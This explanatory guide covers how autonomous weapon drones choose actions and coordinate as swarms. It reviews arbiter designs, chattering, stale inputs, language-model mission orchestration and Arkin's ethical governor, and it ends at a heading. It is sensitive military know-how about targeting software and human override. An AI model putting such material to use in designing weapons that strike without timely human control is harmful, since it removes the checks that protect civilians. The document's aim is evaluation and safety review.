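# How autonomous weapons choose between actions and coordinate with each other, and how to judge whether they will do so safely

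## Establish what the weapon decides for itself

Official definitions usually describe an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a person. Warships have had guns that shoot down incoming missiles this way for decades. The current debate is mostly about drones, which are small, cheap aircraft with a camera and a computer. Many of them fly one way and explode. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that these discussions have covered groups of such weapons only marginally.

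Manufacturers and reporters use "autonomous" more loosely than that definition allows. They apply it both to a weapon that finds its own target and to one that only flies itself the last few hundred metres to a target a person picked. A reviewer who has to approve, test or buy such a weapon therefore first needs to know which decisions the software makes.

### The loop and the four decisions

Every robot, armed or not, repeats a loop. Sensors take readings, such as a camera image, a satellite position or a height. Software uses the readings to estimate where the machine is and what surrounds it. More software picks the next action, the motors carry it out, and the loop starts over, often dozens of times a second. Military staffs know a similar but slower loop, the observe-orient-decide-act loop of the US Air Force colonel John Boyd. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026)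 uses Boyd's loop to show where computers already help commanders. They sort intelligence in the first two stages and rank options in the third. Saying that a machine "decides" something means only that a program's output, not a person's input, determined what happened next.

Several control programs, called behaviours, usually run side by side within the loop, each pursuing one aim. For example, a drone might search a valley for a truck and then keep it in view. One behaviour follows the truck, another keeps the drone inside an approved area, and a third brings the drone home before its battery runs out. The first two conflict when the truck drives out of the area, because following it would mean leaving too. Action selection is how the machine decides what to do next when its behaviours call for different actions. The component that decides, called the arbiter, can be as simple as a fixed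 ranking of the behaviours.

It helps to distinguish four decisions in a weapon's operation: where to move, what to look at, which object counts as a target, and whether to use force. Designers can automate any of these and leave the rest to a person. A drone that flies a programmed route while an operator watches the video and makes the other decisions automates only the movement. A drone that a pilot flies by hand, while software draws boxes around vehicles in the video, automates part of the targeting and none of the movement. Wood and colleagues make a similar distinction between "last mile targeting" and weapons that operate autonomously throughout an engagement (the use of force against a selected target). In last mile targeting, software steers the end of the flight for a weapon that has little other autonomy or has lost its operator. They argue that an objection to one kind does not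 always apply to the other.

Of the four decisions, what to look at gets the least attention and probably deserves more. Suppose the drone over the valley keeps its camera tight on the truck while a group of people walks up from the side. If they never enter the frame, neither the software nor the operator has any reason to hold fire. The operator could redirect the camera at any moment, but nothing in the picture shows a need to.

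The target decision has two steps, proposing a target and approving it. An operator who scans a scene and picks one vehicle out of six does both. If the software draws a box around one vehicle and asks the operator to press "confirm", the operator can only approve or veto the software's choice, and may not consider the other five vehicles at all. Wood and colleagues list automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's suggestion, among the common objections to software that advises commanders, and the same concern applies when an operator is asked to confirm a target.

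People also make some of the decisions long before the flight. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reported in September on a Swedish drone that chose and bombed a target by itself but relied on a map that a person had drawn. Depending on what the map marked, whoever drew it may have made much of the targeting decision. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli argue more generally that debates about human control focus too much on the final decision to attack, when in practice different people exercise different kinds of control at several points up the chain of command.

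### When many drones are a swarm

A swarm is a group of robots that coordinate their actions to work towards a shared goal. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli say that having many systems is not enough to make a swarm; the members must be able to adjust to one another and to a changing environment without waiting for a person to tell them how.

A drone light show is the standard counter-example. Hundreds of aircraft draw a dragon in the sky, but each may be flying a precomputed path with no information about the others. If so, when one drops out, its neighbours do not move to fill the gap.

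This matters commercially because the same companies have begun to sell to both markets. Swarm Defense (2026), a Detroit manufacturer that grew out of a light-show business, advertises "swarm coordination" software that lets one operator fly thousands of drones without collisions. The company says the software adjusts paths in real time, which is more than a fixed show would need. But avoiding collisions is a different task from deciding which drones search the north side of the valley and which search the south. That requires a coordination scheme, a set of rules by which members of a group settle who does what. In some schemes a leader decides, and in others the members bid or vote.

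The number of drones an army fields doesn't show how much they decide for themselves either. MeriTalk's *Army Moves to Equip Every Squad With Small Drones* reports that the US Army had fielded 10,000 small one-way attack drones by mid-September 2026 and was fielding another 30,000. The officer in charge named trained operators as the remaining difficulty, which suggests that people fly these drones one at a time.

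A reviewer can easily test whether drones marketed as a swarm coordinate with each other by removing one halfway through a search exercise and watching the others. If none of them changes what it does, the group is not coordinating the search.

### Where practice stands in late 2026

In 2020, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli wrote that no military swarm was operational. That is probably no longer true, although the public evidence is thin and much of it comes from people with products to sell.

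The best-documented use of autonomous weapons is in Ukraine, and it mostly involves single drones. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports separate results for target recognition and navigation. Software on the drone used to recognise targets at 300 metres. It now does so at about one kilometre on average in combat, and at up to two kilometres in ideal conditions. Autonomous navigation makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed. These performance figures don't measure how often a person still made the target decision.

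*Drone Swarms Go to War*, a newsletter article, reports that the Ukrainian army is deploying small squads of armed drones that use software from the company Swarmer to decide among themselves which attacks first and when. Such a squad would meet the definition of a swarm. The article also calls these swarms a "battlefield staple", but a reviewer should want a count of how often they are used before repeating that claim.

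The main US trials run under Swarm Forge, one of seven "Pace-Setting Projects" for military AI at the Department of War (the Pentagon's new name). The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) runs the project. In its 16 March call for proposals, CDAO (2026) asked industry for ways to handle the "command, control, and collaboration" of autonomous systems, and planned quarterly trials, called Crucibles, in which soldiers and engineers work on the equipment together. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the project is intended to produce "validated swarm packages" that include the platforms and the mission software. Anyone who receives such a package should ask what CDAO validated it against.

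CDAO scheduled the second Crucible for 22 to 26 June at Camp Blanding, a military base in Florida. Jamison (2026), in *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*, reports that CDAO chose 25 companies from 133 submissions, including some that were there only to observe. Selection therefore doesn't show that a company's system worked, or even that it flew.

According to the call, the systems will operate under "meaningful human command". Diplomats more often say "meaningful human control", and the difference may matter. In the military definitions that Ekelhof and Persi Paoli collect, command roughly means deciding what to do, and control means managing how it gets done. A group of drones could therefore be under human command while software decided every detail of how they carried out their orders. The phrase alone doesn't show whether CDAO intends to allow that.

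The most recent trial, on the afternoon of 12 November at the Grafenwoehr training area in Germany, divided the work between soldiers and machines in quite different ways. According to Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Army launches drones from an unmanned ground vehicle in live-fire test* (2026), one drone dropped smoke on a target, and an uncrewed ground vehicle then launched the drones that struck it autonomously. In a separate strike, soldiers flew a drone by hand, using the video from its camera. A second ground vehicle carried a Javelin anti-tank missile on a mount that a person operates remotely.

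*US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany* (Singsit, 2026) describes the event as a test of swarms, with "coordinated drone strikes". Defence Industry Europe's account neither confirms nor contradicts this, since it gives no sign of whether the drones adjusted to one another. It also does not report who chose the target. If the smoke marked the target for the drones that followed, somebody had chosen it before the "autonomous" part began.

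### Auterion's demonstration and its figures

The most detailed public example comes from Auterion, an American drone software company. In a demonstration reported in August 2026, five small quadcopters rose over a farm in Maryland and formed a V. According to RTVI, a Russian-language outlet relaying a Bloomberg report, an operator then pointed out a tank about 200 metres away and assigned each drone its own part of the vehicle. The drones flew to the tank without further steering and hit its side one after another, carrying chalk instead of explosive.

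The operator made the targeting decisions here in unusual detail and also divided the work among the drones, which in a swarm is the job of the coordination scheme. The demonstration showed that the software could hold a formation, stay on a chosen target and correct the flight path. RTVI does not report any test of whether a drone would take over the role of a neighbour that had crashed, so the demonstration shows little about coordination beyond formation flying.

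Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, also said that drones with the company's technology have made about 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine, and that hundreds of strikes have used automatic target recognition. These are a vendor's numbers, and no outside body has published a check on them, but the difference between them shows how broad the term "autonomous" is. If "hundreds" means fewer than a thousand, and those strikes are among the 6,000, then at least five in six of the autonomous strikes were autonomous in some sense that did not include recognising the target.

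Auterion has shipped more than 30,000 of its guidance kits to Ukraine, according to Autonomy Global's *Swarm Forge Program*, which carries the company's own announcement. That number counts kits shipped, not kits used, so it should be kept separate from the other two figures. Each kit on a one-way drone flies only once, so 6,000 strikes would account for at most a fifth of the kits. Auterion told Biggs that it had demonstrated swarms of 22 with the US Marine Corps, a claim that also rests on the company's word.

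Meier has described the human role differently at different times. In February he told McElroy (2026), in *Ukraine’s drone war ignites European production drive*, that a human operator decides on the target and then engages. In the August account, the software can pick the target, and a person has to confirm it before the strike. These may be two products or two modes of one product, so a reviewer should ask which one is on offer. RTVI adds that a version with no person in the sequence is technically possible, so the confirmation step is a matter of policy and configuration, and a later software update could remove it.

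### The table of decisions

The reviewer first makes a table with a row for each decision, recording who or what makes it and whether a person can reverse it in time. To check this, the reviewer adds up the time a person needs to notice a mistake, decide to act and send a command, and the time the drone needs to obey. The total must be less than the time before the decision's effects become irreversible.

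At an assumed speed of 20 metres a second, chosen only for illustration, the drones in Maryland would cover the 200 metres in ten seconds. An operator who needs four seconds to notice a problem and two to send a recall has four seconds to spare, provided that one command recalls the whole group. If each drone needs its own two-second command, the fifth command goes out after fourteen seconds. The drones struck in sequence, so the operator would have had a little more time to recall the last one, but probably not enough to rely on.

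Losing the radio link can take away even that. Meier told McElroy that the drone still hits its target when jamming cuts the video, whereas a human pilot would have lost the target. He presented this as an advantage, and it is one against jamming, but it also means that the weapon carries on when the operator can no longer see a reason to stop it and perhaps can no longer contact it.

The table below covers an earlier Auterion test at Camp Blanding, in which one operator sent three drones with live warheads against three separate targets. Two Vietnamese articles describe the division of labour: Soha's *Một người Mỹ điều khiển 3 UAV tấn công cùng lúc*, which relays the company's press release, and Kiến Thức's *Auterion thử nghiệm bầy đàn drone Skynode tấn công đa mục tiêu*. "Not public" means that neither these articles nor the other coverage of the test answers the question. Dividing the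 work has its own row because, with several drones, a person or a machine must also match drones to targets.

| Decision | Who or what makes it | Can a person reverse it in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Where to move | Software: navigation, formation, collision avoidance and the final approach (Soha; Kiến Thức) | Not public |
| What to look at | Not public | Not public |
| Which object counts as a target | The operator designates the targets (Soha). Whether software proposed them first is not public | Not public once the drones are in flight |
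| Which drone takes which target | The drones share information and divide the targets (Kiến Thức). The rule they follow is not public | Not public |
| Whether to use force | The operator authorises the attack (Soha). Whether before launch or after the drones have found their targets is not public | Not public. Of Auterion's drones in general, Meier says that they still hit if the video fails (McElroy) |

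## Check how one machine chooses between competing actions

The table of decisions shows which decisions the software makes. The reviewer also needs to know how it makes them. That depends on the arbiter, which turns the behaviours' demands into one command. Engineers have built arbiters in at least eight ways since the 1980s. The choice matters because two arbiters that receive the same demands can send a drone in different directions.

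Suppose the drone in the valley is following its truck. A radio mast stands straight ahead, and the edge of the approved area is close on the right. The drone can turn left, fly ahead or turn right. Each of three behaviours scores every heading from 0 to 1 by how well it serves that behaviour's aim. The scores are illustrative.

| Heading | Follow the truck | Avoid obstacles | Stay in the boundary | Total with equal weights | Total with "follow" counted three times |
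|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| Ahead | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Right | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 2.8 |

Most pilots would turn left here. The drone would fall back a little from the truck, but it would avoid the mast and stay well inside the area.

### Fixed priority

The simplest arbiter uses a fixed ranking and follows only the highest-ranked active behaviour. If obstacle avoidance ranks highest, the drone turns right, because that heading has the best obstacle score (0.9). Its boundary score is only 0.1, so the drone misses the mast but may well leave the approved area. Turning left would probably have missed the mast too, but a strict ranking always takes the best score for the top behaviour, even when a slightly lower one would allow a much better score for the next. Designers can fix this with a threshold. For example, the arbiter could drop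 every heading with an obstacle score below 0.5 and then pick the one with the best boundary score, which is left.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made fixed priority popular with an architecture called subsumption, which he described in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986). He built the control system in layers that all run at once. A higher layer can take over from a lower one by suppressing its output, but the lower layer keeps running, so its commands get through again if the higher layer stops sending any. Engineers can also get the bottom layer working before they add the next.

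The word "higher" can mislead a reviewer. In a typical subsumption robot, obstacle avoidance is the lowest layer, so the higher layers added later can suppress it. A vendor who calls obstacle avoidance the "base layer" may therefore mean either that no other layer can override it or that any of them can. The reviewer should ask for a diagram that shows which layers can suppress which.

Rankings also run into cases their designers did not foresee. A text from the University of Auckland numbers the behaviours of a robot that tidies a floor, and higher numbers suppress lower ones. Lifting a small object is number 6, taking it to the rubbish basket is 7, and putting it in is 8. The list mostly works, but it does not specify what the robot should do if its upper touch sensor comes on while it is driving towards a small object. A weapon's list probably has similar gaps, and the reviewer should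 ask how the vendor looked for them.

### State machines and behaviour trees

A state machine keeps the drone in one state at a time, such as "search", "follow" or "go home", and has rules for switching between them. For example, the drone might switch from "search" to "follow" once the truck has been in view for a second, and from any state to "go home" when the battery drops to 30%. The big advantage is that a reviewer can use a diagram of the states and rules to check what happens next from any state.

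The diagrams grow quickly, though. Five states allow up to 20 transitions and ten allow up to 90, and the designer has to decide whether each should exist and what triggers it. If a transition is missing, the drone can get stuck. If two triggers are true at once, the next state may depend on which rule the programmer wrote first.

Programmers first used behaviour trees to control video game characters. The software runs through the tree from the top many times a second. A "fallback" node tries its branches from left to right until one works, and a "sequence" node runs its branches in order and stops if one fails. The valley drone might have a fallback node with three branches: go home if the battery is low, follow the truck if it is in view, and otherwise search.

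The order of the branches is a fixed ranking, so a tree can fail in the same ways as any other such ranking. But engineers can add or remove a branch without rewriting the others. A common fault is a condition that switches rapidly between true and false. If the truck drives under tree cover and keeps going in and out of view, the drone can switch between "follow" and "search" several times in a few seconds and do neither properly.

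### Contests and votes

In every cycle, a winner-take-all arbiter gives control to the behaviour with the strongest demand. This is quick to compute, and it commits the drone to one aim instead of a muddled compromise. In the example, "follow" wins. It scores flying ahead at 1.0, so the drone flies ahead and hits the mast. The obstacle behaviour scored that heading at 0.0, but the arbiter uses only the winner's scores.

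Towle and Nicolescu, who describe an arbiter of this kind, write that running the contest in every program cycle has a similar effect to voting. That may be true over many cycles, if the demand to avoid the mast grows as the drone gets closer to it. But the drone will only avoid the mast if that demand becomes stronger than "follow" while there is still room to turn, so a reviewer should ask at what distance that happens.

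Voting lets every behaviour influence every choice. The best-known example is Julio Rosenblatt's Distributed Architecture for Mobile Navigation, or DAMN. CMU Robotics Institute's *DAMN* explains the procedure:

1. The designer divides the possible steering commands into a fixed set of options.
2. Each behaviour votes for or against every option.
3. The arbiter multiplies each behaviour's votes by a weight that reflects its priority and adds them up.
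4. The option with the highest total goes to the vehicle controller.

With equal weights, the vote in the example picks left, which scores 2.1 against 1.6 for each of the other headings. Voting also makes it easier to combine subsystems that were developed independently, since each one only has to produce votes. *Combining Multiple Goals in a Behavior-Based Architecture* reports that engineers have used DAMN in this way.

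The weights are the weak point of this method. Suppose an engineer thinks the drone loses trucks too easily and raises the weight on "follow" to *w*. The totals are then 0.5*w* + 1.6 for left, 0.6*w* + 1.0 for right and *w* + 0.6 for ahead, so ahead wins when *w* exceeds 2. The last column of the table shows the totals when *w* is 3. The drone then flies into the mast, even though the obstacle behaviour gave that heading its lowest possible score.

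DAMN allows votes against an option, but they only raise the weight another behaviour needs to outvote them. If the obstacle behaviour gives "ahead" a vote of −1 instead of 0, the weight on "follow" has to exceed 4 instead of 2 for the arbiter to choose "ahead". Voting can't rule out an action, so anything the drone must never do needs a separate layer that can block the arbiter's command. The reviewer should also find out who can change the weights. If a unit can edit them in a mission file in the field, a test with the factory weights doesn't cover the other weights the unit might set.

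### Adding up commands, and searching for the best one

Ronald Arkin's motor schemas, from the late 1980s, add up steering commands instead of scores. Each behaviour produces an arrow pointing where it would send the robot, and a stronger command has a longer arrow. The arbiter adds the arrows, and the robot moves along the resulting arrow. This takes very little computing and usually gives smooth motion.

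Adding two good commands can produce a bad one. If one behaviour steers the drone to the left of the mast and another steers it equally strongly to the right, the sideways parts cancel and the drone flies straight at the mast. If a wall stands between the drone and the truck, the pull towards the truck can exactly cancel the push away from the wall, so the drone hovers. Rosenblatt (1997), in *DAMN*, counts it as an advantage of his design that the arbiter selects an action "without the need to average commands".

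MOOS-IvP, an open-source software package for marine robots, extends voting to combinations of heading and speed, plus depth for a submarine. Each behaviour supplies a function that scores every combination, and the helm, the part that steers, searches for the combination with the highest weighted total. Engineers call this multi-objective optimisation.

The method can find actions that a vote between three headings leaves out, such as turning 20 degrees left or continuing ahead at a quarter of the speed. However, the total is still a weighted sum, so a large weight on another behaviour can override the obstacle behaviour. The helm also simplifies the behaviours' functions to keep the search fast. A coarse simplification could miss a narrow hazard such as a mast, so a reviewer should ask how closely the simplified functions match the originals near obstacles and boundaries.

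### Learned selectors and language models

Designers can also train a neural network to choose between actions. A well-known early example is the system that Pope and colleagues at Lockheed Martin described in 2021. They had entered it in the AlphaDogfight Trials, a simulated air combat contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. They trained several networks to fly a simulated F-16 in different styles, such as aggressive or cautious, and then trained another network to pick which one flew at each moment. The system came second out of eight and beat an experienced F-16 pilot in the simulator. The simulator gave the software the opponent's exact position, which a real aircraft would have to estimate.

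Tests have since moved to real aircraft. In 2024, DARPA announced that learned software had flown the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots on board, against a crewed F-16 in close-range exercises in 2023.

The main advantage of a learned selector is that it can handle combinations of circumstances nobody thought to write a rule for. However, reviewers have no rule to read. The designer can show them how the selector behaved in training and in tests, but this is not a good guide to how it will behave in situations unlike those.

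Some companies also use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to assign tasks to vehicles. TechSpot describes a demonstration by the start-up Scout AI in central California. Someone entered a command phrase into the company's Fury Orchestrator software. A model with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) planned the mission and delegated it to smaller models on a ground vehicle and drones. The smaller models, with around 10 billion parameters each, issued their own commands to the software that drives and flies the machines. According to TechSpot, the system located a target and destroyed it with an explosive drone.

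A system like this has arbiters at three or more levels. The large model chooses tasks, the smaller ones choose how to carry them out, and the flight software still has to settle conflicts such as the one with the mast. A reviewer must examine each level and the handovers between them. For example, if the large model instructs a drone to follow a truck out of its area, the reviewer needs to know whether the smaller model rejects the instruction, requests confirmation or carries it out. Language models can also give different answers to slightly different wordings of the same order, so a vendor should show what happens when different people phrase an order in their own words. Scout AI's test was a closed demonstration of its own product, and one successful run is not enough to estimate a failure rate.

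### Chattering

Nearly all these arbiters can chatter, meaning that the machine switches rapidly between two behaviours that rank almost equally. Suppose "follow" has a true score of 0.50 and "search" has 0.49, and sensor noise shifts each score by up to 0.05 either way. If the noise is random and spread evenly over that range, "search" will score higher in about 40% of cycles. An arbiter that simply takes the higher score 30 times a second would then switch behaviours about 14 times a second.

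The usual fix is a switching margin, where the arbiter switches only if a competing behaviour scores higher than the current one by a set amount. In the worst case here, "search" is in control and reads 0.44 while "follow" reads 0.55, a gap of 0.11. A margin of 0.12 is just large enough to prevent every switch caused by noise alone.

The same margin delays switches that the drone should make. Suppose the true scores of "search" and "follow" start equal, and "search" then gains 0.02 a second on "follow". Without noise, the arbiter would take six seconds to switch, and a drone flying at 20 metres a second would cover 120 metres in that time. Designers can avoid the worst delays by setting different margins for different switches, with little or none for a switch to obstacle avoidance. They can instead average several readings or make the drone stay with a behaviour for a minimum time, but both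 methods also delay switches.

A margin also can't stop switching caused by the drone's own movement. Suppose the truck parks just outside the approved area. The drone flies towards it, reaches the edge, turns back, gets far enough inside for "follow" to take over again, and flies back to the edge. A larger margin makes the loops wider and slower but doesn't end them. The designer has to add a rule for this case, such as "wait inside the boundary and keep the camera on the truck".

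### A vehicle that wavered and was lost

*Rule-Based Conflict-Free Decision Framework in Swarm Confrontation* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a case of chattering in an experiment with real robots. Two teams of three small ground vehicles fought each other, using lasers as weapons. Both teams had identical hardware and the same five states: search, track, escape, cooperate and support. The blue team used an ordinary state machine with fixed rules. The red team used a neural network that estimated the probability of each possible next state and took the most probable one. During training, the network lost points for getting stuck and for unstable choices.

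In the encounter the paper reports, a blue vehicle began to track a red one. The red vehicle switched to escaping and then to cooperating, and a second red vehicle came to support it. With both red vehicles in range, the blue vehicle switched back and forth between tracking and escaping, as the state log shows at 42 and 55 seconds, and the second red vehicle then destroyed it.

Dong and colleagues blame the wavering for the loss, and it probably contributed. But the blue vehicle was also outnumbered two to one and got no support from its own team, so it might have lost anyway. A fairer test would repeat this single encounter many times and include a blue team that uses the same fixed rules plus a switching margin, to show whether adding the margin works as well as the neural network.

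A margin sized for sensor noise might not have been enough. The vehicles' position data contained little noise, because it came from a precise motion-capture system, which tracks objects with fixed cameras. Dong and colleagues attribute the wavering to rapid changes in which side had the advantage. These changes were real, and the rules included no good response to them. The red team also had an easier task than it would in the field, because a central computer did the network's calculations and sent the results to the vehicles over a link.

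The learned selector won nearly all of 50 simulated games with teams of three, five and ten, and did better than the state machine and a list of if-then rules. Its opponents always used a state machine, however, so the results are weaker evidence of how it would perform against other kinds of opponents.

The penalty for unstable choices depends on the variance of the network's probabilities, not on the number of switches. If "variance" means the spread between the possible next states, two states at 0.35 and 0.34 would receive almost no penalty, even though a tiny change could reverse their order. If a vendor says it has "trained out" chattering, a reviewer should ask for the number of switches per minute before and after that training.

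### Deadlock, starved behaviours and stale inputs

A deadlock is the opposite problem, where the machine stays in one state or stops moving because nothing in its rules gets it out. The drone that hovers in front of a wall is one example. Another is a state machine that can leave "follow" only when it sees the truck stop, and then loses sight of the truck. A time limit on each state prevents most deadlocks, as long as the next state is safe.

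Learned selectors can also get stuck in one state. Dong and colleagues penalise their network when the probabilities of leaving a state add up to zero. But the vehicle always takes the most probable option, so if the probability of staying is 0.6 in every cycle, it will never leave and the penalty would not apply.

A behaviour is starved when its demands never affect what the machine does. Suppose one of the valley drone's behaviours is meant to swing the camera round every minute to check for people nearby, but ranks below "follow". As long as the truck is in view, the camera never swings round. Nobody watching the drone would notice a fault, because it seems to be following the truck perfectly. To prevent this, the designer can strengthen a demand the longer it goes unmet, or reserve a few seconds in every minute for the camera check.

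Inputs go stale because parts of the software run at different speeds. A camera may produce 30 images a second while a satellite receiver reports a position five times a second. A longer text on the voting architecture, also titled *DAMN*, explains that sensors and the programs that process their data have to run independently, so that the slow ones don't hold up the rest. The arbiter then combines the latest vote from each behaviour, even though some of those votes may be old.

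Suppose the obstacle behaviour crashed two seconds ago, when all three headings were clear and it was scoring each at 0.9. At 20 metres a second, the drone has flown 40 metres since then. If the arbiter keeps using those scores, ahead now totals 2.5 and left totals 2.3, so the drone flies into the mast even though the weights are equal and the arbiter is working. Dropping the old scores doesn't help, because ahead still wins by 1.6 to 1.4. The arbiter needs to check the age of every input and do something safe when an essential one is too old.

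### A drone that ranked objects and chose one

The same faults matter more when the arbiter ranks objects instead of headings. In January 2026, the Swedish arms maker BAE Systems Bofors tested a drone from its ALMA programme (Affordable Loitering Modular Ammunition) with software from Scaleout, a Swedish start-up. This was the test Amir reported on, with the human-drawn map. According to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, the drone detected and located targets, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The search took about 200 seconds and the whole mission less than 320.

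Tom's Hardware also reports that people had set the mission's parameters "to engage an armored engineering vehicle". If those parameters named the type of vehicle, the software mostly had to find one. If they only gave general preferences, the software had much more choice. The reviewer would need to see the parameters to know which was the case.

The ranking rule is not public. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure*, the company's web page on the test, mentions only "mission requirements and real-time environmental data". Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), a February post about another flight, gives slightly more detail. It says the software ranked objects with a "weighted scoring formula" and updated the list continuously. The post mentions that objects can differ in type, number of sightings and confidence, but it doesn't give the formula's terms or weights.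 Tom's Hardware treats that flight as a separate demonstration, so ALMA may have used a different formula.

The missing details could change the outcome. Suppose a drone has to choose which of two vehicles to track, and its formula adds a score for type to a score for confidence. One vehicle seems to be the type the operator wants (1.0), but the software's confidence is low (0.4). The other is a less relevant type (0.5), which the software identifies with high confidence (0.95). The drone tracks the less relevant vehicle, which scores 1.45 against 1.40, because a weighted sum lets high confidence make up for being the wrong type.

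A ranking also always puts something first. If the only vehicles in the valley are farm trucks, one of them will top the list, and the drone will hold fire only if its rules include a minimum score or some other condition for choosing no target. Neither Scaleout page mentions a minimum score.

The drone can also change its choice during a mission. Scaleout says the system can react without an operator if a higher-priority target appears. There is no public information on whether the system has a switching margin. If an operator approved the first target, the reviewer needs to know whether that approval also covers the second.

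Scaleout's February drone could also fly to the last known position of an object it had lost from view. The software stored the position, the time of the last sighting and the confidence at that time to help decide whether to continue. Scaleout has also not published how old a sighting could be before the drone gave up.

Tom's Hardware reports that a pilot stood by as a failsafe during the ALMA test and that the mission could run without communications. No pilot could step in during a loss of communications. Even with a working link, the pilot had about two minutes between the end of the search and the end of the mission, and would have needed to see the ranking to know it was wrong.

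### The records to ask for

Reviewers can't find most of these faults by watching a drone fly. They need a log of every cycle of the loop, including the demands the drone didn't act on.

| Fault | What to record | How the fault shows |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong priority or weight | Every behaviour's scores, and the weights or ranking in force | The command has a very low score for obstacles or the boundary |
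| Chattering | The state or behaviour in control, and the scores | Two behaviours alternate while the surroundings barely change |
| Deadlock | The state, the command and the drone's movement | The same state, or a command near zero, long after the drone should have moved on |
| Starved behaviour | Each behaviour's demand, and whether it affected the command | A demand lasts for minutes and changes nothing |
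| Stale input | The time when the sensor took each reading | A reading gets older while the arbiter keeps using it |
| Poor choice of object | The full ranked list, the parts of each score and any minimum | The top object scores badly, or the order changes without a new sighting |
| Unexplained choice by a learned selector or language model | The exact inputs and outputs, and the version of the model | Almost identical inputs lead to different choices |

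Scaleout's detection record contains each object's type and position in the image, along with the confidence and time of the detection, according to its February post. That is enough to reconstruct what the drone detected, but not why it ranked one object above another.

Counting switches is not enough to diagnose chattering. Dong and colleagues treat the losing vehicle's switches as a fault, but in a caption to their state logs they describe frequent switches as a sign of adaptability. Either interpretation can be right, depending on whether the situation had changed, so the log has to include the scores and sensor readings as well as the states.

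Such a log fits easily on a cheap memory card, though vendors may object that it is too large. Ten behaviours that each score 100 options 30 times a second produce 30,000 numbers a second. At four bytes each, that is about 144 megabytes for a 20-minute flight. The video takes more space, but the drone can store it at a lower quality. A one-way drone destroys its memory card when it explodes, so the vendor should collect the logs in test flights of a recoverable drone with an inert payload.

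The reviewer can then ask the vendor to replay a log through the arbiter on the ground and check that it produces the same commands. Replaying the log with one behaviour switched off at a time shows what each contributes. In the three-heading example with equal weights, the drone still turns left when "follow" is off, turns right when the boundary behaviour is off, and flies into the mast when the obstacle behaviour is off. If switching off a behaviour never changes a command in hours of varied flights, the behaviour is probably starved, and the drone may not have the protection its documentation describes.

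## Check what can block an action and what happens by default

A veto layer is software or hardware outside the arbiter that can block an action the arbiter has chosen but cannot choose one itself. No weighting in the arbiter can override a prohibition in this layer.

An engineer might try to get the same protection by giving the obstacle behaviour a very large weight. In the three-heading example, with the other weights at 1, any obstacle weight above 3.5 makes the drone turn right and risk leaving the approved area, as it did under a fixed ranking.

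A veto only removes the unacceptable headings, and the arbiter still chooses among the rest. Suppose the layer blocks every heading with an obstacle score below 0.5. This rules out "ahead" at any weight. The drone then turns left unless the weight on "follow" exceeds 6, in which case it turns right, towards the boundary. A second veto on boundary scores below 0.5 blocks the right turn too, so the drone turns left whatever the weights are.

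These vetoes still depend on the behaviours' own scores, so if the obstacle behaviour crashes, its stale score could let an unsafe action through. A good veto layer takes its own measurements, for example from a separate distance sensor. It also sits between the arbiter and the motors or weapon, so no command can bypass it.

### The ethical governor

The best-known veto layer for the use of force is the "ethical governor", named after the device that James Watt fitted to steam engines to keep their speed within limits. Ronald Arkin, the roboticist behind motor schemas, proposed it in a 2007 report, and his team at Georgia Tech had a prototype running in simulation by 2009. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), his final report to the US Army Research Office, describes the approach as "post facto suppression of unethical behavior", meaning that the governor blocks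 an unethical action after the behaviours have proposed it but before the machine carries it out. The 2007 report also recommended designing the limits into the behaviours from the start, which would make the governor a second check.

The governor runs only while the machine has authorisation to use force and a person has accepted responsibility. It then works as follows:

1. The behaviours propose using force, and the governor intercepts the command.
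2. One program turns sensor readings, maps and mission data into true-or-false statements, such as "the target is inside the approved area".
3. The governor checks whether the software has identified the target with enough certainty. People set the threshold before the mission.
4. It checks every active prohibition. If even one applies, it blocks the command.
5. It looks for a positive authorisation, meaning at least one active rule that calls for force in this situation. If it finds none, it blocks the command.
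6. It estimates the harm to civilians and blocks the command if no available option keeps that harm within a set limit.
7. After a block, the machine resumes its mission, and the governor reports which rule was responsible.

Step 5 makes holding fire the default. With prohibitions alone, the machine could fire in any situation that the rule-writers had not thought of.

In one simulated test, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, inside an area where the mission allowed attacks. Arkin's team had set the drone's behaviours to propose an attack on any identified enemy. The governor blocked the attack because one prohibition covered targets near cultural landmarks, and the cemetery counted as one.

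The governor could only do this because its data included the cemetery. The prohibition applies when the software has identified the target and the target is near a landmark. If nobody has marked the cemetery, the program has no statement that the target is near a landmark. It probably treats a missing statement as false, so the prohibition would not apply. A safer rule would require evidence that somebody has checked the area for protected sites. A reviewer can test for this fault by deleting a landmark from the map in simulation and running the mission again.

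Step 6 helps choose the action as well as veto it, because the prototype searched weapons and release positions for an acceptable combination. A fault in that search could cause harm that a component limited to blocking actions could not. Reviewers should ask vendors to keep choosing and blocking separate.

The governor was a research prototype. The 2007 report calls its steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision" in its conclusion, which Schneier reproduces in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*. Communications of the ACM reported that it was unclear when, if ever, the Pentagon intended to use the system.

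### What the governor can't see or weigh

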